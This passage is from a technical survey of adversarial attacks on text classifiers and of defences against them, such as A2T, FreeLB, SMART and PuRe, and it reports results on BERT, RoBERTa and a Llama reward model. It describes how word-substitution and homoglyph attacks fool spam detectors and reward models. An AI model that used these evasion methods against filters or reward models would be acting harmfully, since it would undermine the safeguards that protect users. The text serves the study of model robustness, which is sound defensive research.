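Ivgi and Berant measured the difference with two attacks, TextFooler and their own BFF. BFF also replaces words with synonyms, but it keeps a list of the versions it has tried and can go back to an earlier one when the current one leads nowhere. Both attacks could change at most 10% of the words. A test review counted towards accuracy under attack only if it withstood both attacks, with 2,000 queries allowed for each. These are the results for BERT on IMDB:

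| Texts added to the originals | Accuracy under attack | Training time, as a multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 |
| 4 random synonym versions of each review | 57.0% | 4.5 |
| 8 random synonym versions of each review | 60.9% | 8 |
| TextFooler, one-off | 49.0% | 56 |
| TextFooler, against the current model | 67.4% | 58 |
| BFF, one-off | 54.3% | 60 |
| BFF, against the current model | 78.9% | 271 |

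Repeating the BFF attack gained nearly three times as much as using it once, but training that ordinarily took an hour would take more than 11 days. Repeated TextFooler attacks seem like a better trade-off, since they took hardly any longer than the one-off attack and gained far more.

Surprisingly, four random versions per review helped more than one adversarial example in this table, even though they come from the same synonym lists and need no queries to the model. Random noise had given almost no protection with images of digits. Text may differ because a replaceable word in these reviews had only 3.6 permitted synonyms on average, so training on random samples soon covers most of them.

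On other data the advantage of repeated attacks was smaller. For short film reviews, accuracy under attack was 80.5% after ordinary training, 84.6% with one-off BFF examples and 85.3% with repeated ones. Those reviews had only about 28 permitted versions each, which left little for a second attack to find. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the three figures were 50.0%, 62.3% and 68.7%. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed level or rose slightly in nearly every case.

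Wrong labels probably don't explain much of the gain on IMDB. Ivgi and Berant had 25 graduate students in NLP label original and altered texts. The students labelled 96.0% of the BFF versions of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98.0% of the originals. The gap was wider for the Wikipedia questions (83.5% compared with 89.0%).

These results also help explain Morris and colleagues' finding that neither TextFooler's nor TFAdjusted's examples made BERT significantly more robust. Morris and colleagues had also generated their examples once and then trained new models on them.

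### A2T, a cheaper attack for training

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack that would be fast enough to repeat. They call the whole procedure A2T, for "Attacking to Training". It minimises

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L\big(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y\big) \Big],$$

where $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds for the original $x$ under the current parameters $\theta$. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss on the altered text, which keeps the label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the altered texts count, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1, so that both terms count equally.

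Training proceeds in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training set:

1. Train for one epoch on the original texts only.
2. Shuffle the training texts and attack them one after another, with the current model as the victim. Skip any text on which the attack fails. Stop when the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set, or when there are no texts left to attack.
3. Train for one epoch on the originals plus these examples.
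4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with a new set of adversarial examples each time.

A2T therefore runs the attack from scratch three times, more often than one-off augmentation but less often than methods that attack at every training step. Yoo and Qi avoided attacking that often because an attack on text usually needs its own neural networks, for instance to compare meanings, and these would have to share the graphics processor's memory with the model being trained.

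The 20% target means 4,000 adversarial examples for the 20,000 IMDB reviews in the training set. Yoo and Qi tried different percentages for BERT on IMDB and found that 20% gave the best result and that higher values did not reliably make the model more robust. The target becomes harder to reach as the model grows more robust, because more attacks fail. The attack succeeded on 12.7% of test reviews against the fully trained model. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would produce only about 2,500 examples.

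The A2T attack works like TextFooler but saves time in two places. TextFooler's ranking takes one query per word, or a couple of hundred for a typical IMDB review. A2T instead ranks each word by

$$I(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \big\rVert_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for the word $x_i$. This is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient for that word, so it is large if small shifts of the word's vector would change the loss a lot. One forward and one backward run of the model give the importance of every word in the text. With this change alone, the time TextFooler needed to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

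A2T also uses less memory to check whether the altered text keeps its meaning. TextFooler's sentence encoder can take up 9 gigabytes of the processor's memory, while A2T uses DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs about a tenth of that. The complete A2T attack took 5,988 seconds, roughly a third of TextFooler's time. At these speeds, one attack on each of the 20,000 training reviews would take four days with TextFooler and about 33 hours with A2T.

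### How far the protection extends

Yoo and Qi trained BERT in this way on four datasets and then attacked the models with A2T and five other attacks. One of these, A2T-MLM, is a variant of A2T that takes its substitute words from a masked language model, as BAE does. PWWS and PSO take theirs from two different dictionaries. Each cell gives the attack success rate after ordinary training, then after training with A2T.

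| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
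| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The model became much harder to fool with A2T, the attack used in its training. On IMDB, it also became somewhat harder to fool with every other attack. On the other three datasets, most of the other attacks worked nearly as well as before, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose by two points. PSO was the main exception, as its success rate fell considerably on Yelp as well as IMDB. PSO and A2T get their synonyms from different sources, so the model can't have resisted PSO by memorising A2T's word list.

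TextFooler's results are striking because it looks for synonyms in the same kind of word vectors as A2T. The most likely explanation is that A2T's constraints are much stricter, so its examples cover only a small part of the changes TextFooler is allowed to make. Some of TextFooler's remaining successes are probably invalid examples rather than mistakes by the model. Yoo and Qi did not have people check these examples, so we can't separate the two causes using the table.

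They also trained models with A2T-MLM, and these resisted BAE better than the A2T models on three of the four datasets. On SNLI, for example, BAE's success rate fell to 60.9%, compared with 75.9% after A2T training. But TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose to 67.7%. Training on one way of choosing substitutes mostly protects against attacks that choose them in the same way.

The two kinds of training also affected accuracy on unaltered text differently. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the test set from its training dataset and on a related dataset it had not seen.

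| Training data | Test data | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 93.97% |
| | Yelp | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% | 91.73% |
| Short film reviews | Same | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 85.65% |
| | Yelp | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% | 89.46% |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 96.46% |
| | IMDB | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% | 88.77% |
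| SNLI | SNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 90.57% |
| | MNLI | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% | 72.82% |

A2T had little effect on clean accuracy. Most of its gains were under one percentage point, and its largest effect on a dataset not used in training was a loss of about two points. A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in all eight rows. Yoo and Qi suspect that the masked language model often proposes words that change a text's meaning, which would make some training labels wrong.

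To separate the effect of attacking from the effect of having more text, Yoo and Qi also trained models on paraphrases, which they made by translating training texts into German and back (last column). They added about as many paraphrases as A2T adds adversarial examples. On IMDB, this reduced the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, about a third of the reduction from A2T training. The paraphrases helped less on the other datasets.

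SSMBA, another method that doesn't attack the model, blanks out words and uses a masked language model to fill them in. On IMDB, it protected slightly better against A2T-MLM than A2T training did, with an attack success rate of 59.6% compared with 61.7%. Yoo and Qi did not run TextFooler against the models trained on paraphrases or SSMBA texts, so it is unclear how much of the drop in TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% required adversarial examples.

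### Old examples and fresh attacks

In the same study, the A2T model's measured robustness depended heavily on whether the test used old adversarial examples or new ones. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples from Yelp that had fooled the ordinary BERT, and the A2T model labelled 87.2% of them correctly. But a new TextFooler attack aimed at the A2T model succeeded slightly more often than it had against the ordinary one. On IMDB, the A2T model labelled 94.0% of the old examples correctly, but a new attack on it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

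Si and colleagues' experiment with random seeds explains the discrepancy. A new model will get many old adversarial examples right just because it is a different model, so a test on stored examples shows a gain even if the defence does nothing. An attacker who can query the new model will search for that model's weak points, and only a fresh attack measures how easy they are to find. Researchers often don't say which test they used, and Si and colleagues had to email some of them to find out.

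When they tested with new attacks, one-off augmentation gave uneven results. It raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB and from 3.0% to 9.0% on short film reviews. On AG's News, it raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained for longer, from 25.5% to 44.6%. They got larger gains by also training on blends of two texts, made by averaging the model's internal vectors for the texts and averaging their labels to match. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB to 51.8%, compared with 12.5% for augmentation alone.

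Attacking the trained model afresh is still a weak test if the same attack was used in training. The model may have learned something peculiar to that attack, as the question-answering model BiDAF apparently did when it learned to discount the last sentence of a paragraph. A developer can't choose which attack a spammer will use, so the success rate of attacks not used in training is more useful. For the model trained with A2T on short film reviews, TextFooler's 90.6% success rate is therefore a better measure of safety than A2T's own 13.2%.

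### Eleven defences under the same rules

Defences from separate papers are hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences for BERT under the same rules. An attack could try at most 50 substitutes for each word and make up to 50 queries per word of text. It had to keep a sentence-similarity score of at least 0.84 and could change at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review. The table gives accuracy under attack for ordinary training and two of the defences.

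| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| | With adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| | With adversarial examples | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

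Adding adversarial examples roughly doubled accuracy under attack on the news texts, where it was among the better defences. It helped much less on the long film reviews, which can be altered in far more ways. FreeLB++, which shifts word vectors instead of replacing words, did better in five of the six comparisons. However, FreeLB++ is the team's own method, and they chose its settings during the same study.

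A2T was not among the eleven. The most similar method is the augmentation in the table, which generates its adversarial examples before training and has the advantage of using the same attack as the test. On IMDB, that augmentation gained about 9 points of accuracy under TextFooler. Yoo and Qi's figures imply a gain of about 18 points for A2T, from 14% to 32%, if their success rates count only reviews that the model first labelled correctly. The attack settings differ too much to rank the two methods, but the larger gain is consistent with Ivgi and Berant's finding that repeating the attack during training helps.

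The benchmark also shows how much a defence can benefit from using the attacker's list of synonyms. Several defences rely on such a list, and their developers had often tested them against attackers who used the same one. Li and colleagues gave attackers and defenders different lists, with considerable overlap. Sharing the attacker's list raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Developers cannot count on having the attacker's list, so the lower figures are the realistic ones.

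A defence can also look strong because it hides the scores that an attack uses to guide its search. SAFER combines a model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a text. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. The votes were nearly unanimous, so swapping a single word seldom changed the output, and TextFooler had no falling score to follow. Attacks that need only the label would not depend on that score. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when testing such defences.

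### Experiments from 2026

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, compared with at most a few hundred million for BERT and RoBERTa. They used it as a reward model, which scores a chat assistant's answers so that developers can train the assistant to give better ones. The response that the dataset marks as better should get the higher score, so there is a right answer even though the task isn't classification. An attack edits the worse response until it scores higher than the better one.

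During training, the researchers altered each response in one step and penalised the model if the altered version scored higher than the original. They compared several kinds of alteration, including "simple edits", which changed letters or deleted, duplicated or swapped words. The combined training used these edits along with shifted word vectors and inserted sentences.

| Training | HotFlip's success | Success of simple edits | Success of masked-model swaps | Average edits in masked-model attacks |
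|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 48.6 |
| On HotFlip swaps | 68.3% | 73.7% | 97.0% | 76.2 |
| On simple edits | 88.0% | 67.0% | 96.0% | 71.4 |
| Combined | 64.7% | 62.7% | 97.0% | 83.1 |

The pattern from the smaller models largely holds. Training on HotFlip swaps helped most against HotFlip and somewhat less against simple edits. Attacks that used swaps proposed by a masked language model still succeeded almost every time, but they needed more edits, so the training had an effect that the success rate doesn't capture. The limits on the attacks were also unusually high. Each could run for 512 rounds and try 256 versions per round, or about 131,000 in all, whereas TextFooler needs about a thousand queries for a long film review. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits make the models look more robust than they are.

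Training on HotFlip swaps did little to protect against attacks that add text. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into the better response raised its score in 2.33% of trials after ordinary training and in 2.04% after training on swaps. Training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.03%. The general quality of the reward model's judgements hardly changed under any of these methods. Experiments that vary only model size could show whether larger models gain more from such training.

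The kind of attack also matters in spam detection. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a BERT detector that caught 99.0% of unaltered spam messages. It still caught 96.9% when they inserted extra characters, but only 41.3% when they used homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A message altered with homoglyphs looks the same on the screen, so the label it inherits from the original is still correct. Salman and colleagues also checked that the altered messages survive delivery over a real phone network.

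They then trained detectors on some kinds of alteration and tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely to similar edits, but a substantial gap remained for homoglyphs. To address this, they combined detectors that differed in design and in how they split text into pieces, and blocked a message even if only a minority of the detectors classified it as spam. This caught far more of the altered messages but also blocked more legitimate ones.

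## Experiments that train on altered word vectors

Searching for altered texts is slow, so researchers can instead shift the word vectors along the gradient and train the model on the shifted vectors.

### One step along the gradient

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought this method to text. They join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$. They then look for the shift $r$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that most raises the loss $L$. For a small shift, the loss is roughly linear:

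$$L(s + r) \approx L(s) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(s).$$

Only the product $g \cdot r$ depends on the shift. For a fixed length of $r$, it is largest when $r$ points in the same direction as $g$, so the best shift is

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_2$ is the length of $g$. Miyato and colleagues put a minus sign in front because their $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which is the loss with its sign reversed.

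Take a text that consists of the single word "great", with the made-up vector (1.2, 0.5). Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The gradient has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so

$$r = 0.1 \times \frac{(3, 4)}{5} = (0.06, 0.08).$$

The shifted vector is (1.26, 0.58), and the loss rises by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. A shift of the same length, (0.1, 0), would raise the loss by only 0.3. A shift of (0.08, −0.06), at right angles to the gradient, would hardly change it.

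An average IMDB review has 239 words, and each vector in the experiment had 256 numbers, so $s$ contains about 61,000 numbers. At every training step, the method computes $r$ for the current model, then lowers the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at $s + r$, using the same label for both. Training could make the shifts harmless by scaling up all the word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the vectors to a fixed mean and variance.

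The method reduced an LSTM's error rate on unaltered IMDB test reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. It also rearranged the word vectors. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after ordinary training, but the 19th after adversarial training. Words of opposite meaning have to move apart so that a small shift in a vector does not turn praise into criticism.

Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only for regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training texts too closely. They did not offer it as a defence, because the shifted vectors match no words and an attacker presumably has no access to the vectors inside the model.

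### The model's own prediction in place of the label

The one-step method needs the correct label to compute the loss. Virtual adversarial training doesn't. It penalises the model if a small shift changes its prediction, whatever that prediction is. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities before and after the shift:

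$$D(r) = \sum_y p(y \mid s) \log \frac{p(y \mid s)}{p(y \mid s + r)}.$$

If a review has a 0.9 probability of being positive before the shift and 0.7 after it, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

Finding the worst shift takes an extra step, because the gradient gives no direction at the starting point. $D$ is zero when $r$ is zero and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. The next term of the approximation describes how steeply $D$ curves upwards:

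$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. The worst shift of length $\epsilon$ points in the direction of greatest curvature, which is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

Computing $H$ for 61,000 numbers would take far too much computation, but a method called power iteration can find the direction of greatest curvature without computing $H$. It starts with a random direction $d$, multiplies it by $H$ and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns $d$ towards the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying gives (2.4, 0.8), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling. A second round gives (0.997, 0.08), which points almost exactly along the first axis.

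The product $Hd$ is approximately the gradient of $D$ a tiny distance $\xi$ along $d$, divided by $\xi$. One backward run of the model therefore supplies it, and the shift has the same form as before:

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r = \xi d}.$$

Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough in their tests on images, where training took at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

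The penalty needs no labels, so training can also include unlabelled texts. The LSTM's error rate on IMDB fell to 5.91% when training included 50,000 unlabelled reviews along with the 25,000 labelled ones. But on short film reviews, with 9,596 labelled texts and 7.9 million unlabelled ones, the method raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the penalty on unlabelled texts outweighed the ordinary loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. The penalty can also limit the harm from wrong labels. *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels* (Lee, Kim and Seo, 2022) reports that when half of the training labels for AG's News were corrupted, accuracy was 89.2% with the penalty and 75.4% without it.

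### FreeLB and SMART

A single step relies on the loss being roughly linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used on images, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With $K$ steps, it needs about $K$ extra runs of the model for every update of the parameters. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, get more out of those runs:

1. Start with a small random shift of the word vectors.
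2. Run the model forwards and backwards on the shifted vectors. The backward run gives the gradient for the parameters as well as the gradient for the shift.
3. Store the parameter gradient. Use the other gradient to move the shift one step in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten the shift if it is now longer than $\epsilon$.
4. After $K$ rounds, average the stored gradients and update the parameters once.

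PGD would train only on the final shift, whereas FreeLB trains on all the shifts along the way. In effect, it replaces each batch of texts with a batch $K$ times as large. The objective is approximately

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L(\theta, x + \delta_t, y) \right],$$

where $x$ stands for the word vectors of a text and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of shifts within reach after $t$ steps.

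Fine-tuning RoBERTa involves dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network each time it processes an input, so each step would normally attack a slightly different network. FreeLB switches off the same parts in all $K$ rounds. On RTE, a small inference task, median accuracy over five training runs was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB when the switched-off parts changed between rounds, and 88.1% with FreeLB when they stayed the same.

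SMART turns the idea of virtual adversarial training into a penalty for fine-tuning large language models. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \tilde{x}_i - x_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i; \theta), f(x_i; \theta)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the model's probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The function $\ell_s$ adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, these are 0.12 and 0.15, so the penalty is 0.27. SMART also has a second component, which discourages each update from changing the model's predictions much. It shifts no word vectors.

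Both papers report gains on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. FreeLB raised BERT's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa had already passed the human score of 87.1, so these gains are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets of three GLUE tasks.

| Training | Natural language inference (MNLI, 393,000 training texts) | Film reviews (SST-2, 67,000) | Inference (RTE, 2,500) |
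|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 96.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 90.5% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| FreeLB | 90.6% | 96.8% | 88.1% |
| SMART | 91.1% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

The gains are largest on RTE, which has the least training data. Regularisation would be expected to help most there, since a large model can easily overfit 2,500 examples. Zhu and colleagues point out that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points, but tends to raise it on text.

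### Whether the direction matters

If the benefit comes from regularisation, random shifts might do as well as adversarial ones. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow argue against this. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, and a shift at right angles leaves the loss nearly unchanged. With 61,000 numbers, a random shift typically changes the linear part of the loss only about 1/250 as much as an adversarial shift of the same length. They also tested random shifts on IMDB:

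| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random shifts, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Adversarial shifts, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Random shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial training, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

Adversarial shifts were better in both comparisons, but random shifts achieved about two fifths of the gain from virtual adversarial training when training also used the unlabelled reviews. Image experiments with the same method suggest that the direction of the shift matters most when labels are scarce. On handwritten digits with 60,000 labels, the error rate was 1.11% after ordinary training, 0.84% with random shifts and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. With 100 labels, it was 6.81% with random shifts and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training.

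The evidence for large pretrained models is weaker. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, cite two earlier papers that got similar gains from random perturbations. Their own experiments with BERT also show that the gains depend on the task:

| Training | MNLI (inference) | DREAM (questions about dialogues) | HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning) | RACE (reading comprehension) |
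|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 63.0% | 39.4% | 65.3% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 63.8% | 36.0% | 63.0% |
| FreeLB | 85.5% | 64.1% | 39.8% | 62.8% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 64.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| CreAT | 85.3% | 66.0% | 40.5% | 68.0% |

All the methods helped on MNLI, but PGD, FreeLB and SMART lowered accuracy on RACE by 2 points or more. Changing the step size lowered FreeLB's accuracy on HellaSwag from 39.8% to 36.6%, a larger difference than most of the gains. *BERTer* (2024) likewise reports that SMART's penalty improved accuracy on only one of the three tasks tried, paraphrase detection.

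Wu and colleagues explain the failures by examining how the shifts affect different parts of the model. BERT turns the text into context-dependent vectors, and a small classifier then turns those into an answer. On HellaSwag, the adversarial shifts raised the loss a lot but disturbed the context-dependent vectors no more than random shifts did. The attack was mostly fooling the classifier, so training did little for the rest of the model. Their method, CreAT, therefore looks for shifts that also make the context-dependent vectors as different as possible from the originals. It was the only method in the table that improved on ordinary training in all four tasks. This suggests that the direction of the shift can matter, though raising the loss may be the wrong way to choose it.

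Jiang and colleagues' own results raise a related doubt about how much SMART's gains depend on adversarial shifts. They retrained BERT with each of SMART's two components removed in turn. On RTE, accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary training, 71.2% with full SMART, 71.2% with only the adversarial penalty, and 70.8% with only the limit on how fast predictions change. Either component alone gave all or nearly all of the gain, although the second involves no adversarial shifts. On MNLI, however, the penalty accounted for most of the gain. Accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary training, 84.8% with only the limit, and 85.6% with full SMART.

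### Shifts that match no word

Higher scores on ordinary test texts don't show that a model can resist real substitutions. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to shifts in the word vectors. For each text, they used 2,000 gradient steps to search for the small shift that most raised the loss. On RTE, the median increase in loss was 0.00051 after ordinary training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. FreeLB thus made the model more stable against these shifts, which don't correspond to changes anyone could type.

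They also call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, since it can change the vectors in ways no edit could. That would be true only if the permitted shifts were large enough to include the edits. In one of their checks, a shift could be up to 1% of the length of the text's joined vectors. In a 20-word text whose word vectors all have the same length, this is about 4.5% of the length of one word vector. Replacing a word with one whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the original moves the vector by about 77% of its length, some 17 times as far. In SMART, each number in a word vector could change by at most 0.00001. Training on such small shifts may still help against word substitutions, even though the permitted shifts don't include those substitutions.

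Attacks that use real words can show how much training on altered word vectors helps. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* compares several methods on BERT, using complete test sets. The table gives accuracy under attack for two of these test sets. The second test set's task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
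|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| | PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| | FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 36.6% | 20.9% |
| | DNE | 86.7% | 10.9% | 24.1% | 19.7% |
| | PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
| Subjective or objective | Ordinary | 97.4% | 25.3% | 63.2% | 42.0% |
| | PGD | 97.2% | 46.9% | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| | FreeLB | 97.5% | 44.4% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
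| | DNE | 95.8% | 48.5% | 59.5% | 62.4% |
| | PuRe | 96.8% | 67.9% | 80.1% | 73.8% |

Training with PGD and FreeLB made BERT harder to fool with edits to the text itself, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the protection on film reviews was slight. TextFooler still succeeded on 88% of the reviews that the FreeLB model had labelled correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary training. Models trained with PGD gained less on GLUE than those trained with FreeLB, but withstood all three attacks about as well or better.

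Gains on fixed sets of adversarial texts are similarly modest. Wu and colleagues tested FreeLB on AdvGLUE, from which people had removed invalid examples. It raised BERT's average accuracy from 35.4% to 37.6%. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 42.0% on RTE but fell from 32.3% to 31.6% on film reviews. On questions altered by AddSent, the average F1 rose from 65.7 to 67.4.

It is unclear whether altering vectors or altering text gives better protection. FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's limit on the length of the shift, mostly beat augmentation in the comparison of eleven defences. This result is consistent with the idea that the usual shifts are too small to cover real substitutions, but FreeLB++ was compared only with one-off augmentation. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing time and then generate new attacks against each trained model.

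### Staying among the synonyms

Another answer to the objection is to allow only shifts towards real synonyms. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) and ASCC, two defences from 2021, replace the vector of a word with a weighted average of its own vector and those of its synonyms:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

Suppose "great" is at (1.2, 0.5), "superb" at (1.4, 0.9) and "excellent" at (1.0, 0.9). Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the vector (1.22, 0.70), which lies inside the triangle formed by the three word vectors, called their convex hull. Giving one synonym all the weight produces that synonym's vector, so the convex hull contains every substitution on the list as well as their mixtures. The weights are continuous, so training can still follow a gradient instead of searching through combinations of words. Some methods that prove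 robustness to word substitution rely on similar regions.

DNE draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1, and then adjusts the mixtures to increase the model's error. When classifying a text, it combines the model's predictions for several random mixtures. ASCC uses gradients to find the weights that increase the model's error most. It favours weights that put nearly all the weight on one word, since an even mixture of several synonyms does not match any word's vector.

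The comparison of eleven defences showed that both methods lose much of their protection when the attacker uses a different synonym list from theirs. Even when they used the attacker's own list, they were less robust to TextFooler on AG's News than FreeLB++, which uses no list.

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, DNE improved accuracy on the film reviews and the subjective sentences under TextFooler and PWWS, which use synonyms. Under TextBugger, which also misspells words, it did worse than ordinary training on five of six datasets, presumably because a misspelling lies outside the region. It also lowered clean accuracy more than the other methods in the table did. On a paraphrase task, clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 73.0%, although accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.3% to 22.0%.

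### A defence without adversarial examples

The most effective method in the table above, PuRe (2025), uses neither altered texts nor shifted vectors in training. It changes how the model summarises a text. BERT's last layer produces one vector for each word or part of a word, and these vectors tend to share a dominant direction. PuRe removes that direction separately for each text. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the vectors and $v_1$ is their dominant direction (the first principal component), the new matrix is

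$$X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}.$$

For example, suppose a text has two word vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first axis dominates, so $v_1$ is (1, 0). The operation removes the component the vectors share and leaves the parts that differ, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model then combines these into one vector for the whole text, and fine-tuning proceeds as usual with the operation built in.

PuRe is based on the hypothesis that attacks exploit the few directions to which a model is most sensitive, so spreading the information more evenly should leave fewer weak spots. On the film reviews, PuRe raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Adding adversarial examples to the training data, up to four per text, gave less protection than PuRe, and the benefit levelled off as the number grew.

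All three attacks in this comparison use the model's probabilities to guide their search, and PuRe finds the dominant direction with a randomised approximation. Some of the gain could therefore come from giving the attacker less useful feedback, as with SAFER's majority vote. A label-only attack would be a good way to check this.

PuRe is also much less effective on newer generative models. On film reviews, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and did not improve accuracy under TextBugger. Removing three directions instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, with clean accuracy at 91.2%, compared with 93.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing five added only another half a point under TextFooler and reduced clean accuracy to 87.6%. This is probably because several directions dominate in such models, so removing any one of them has less effect.

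## Experiments on model size and computing power

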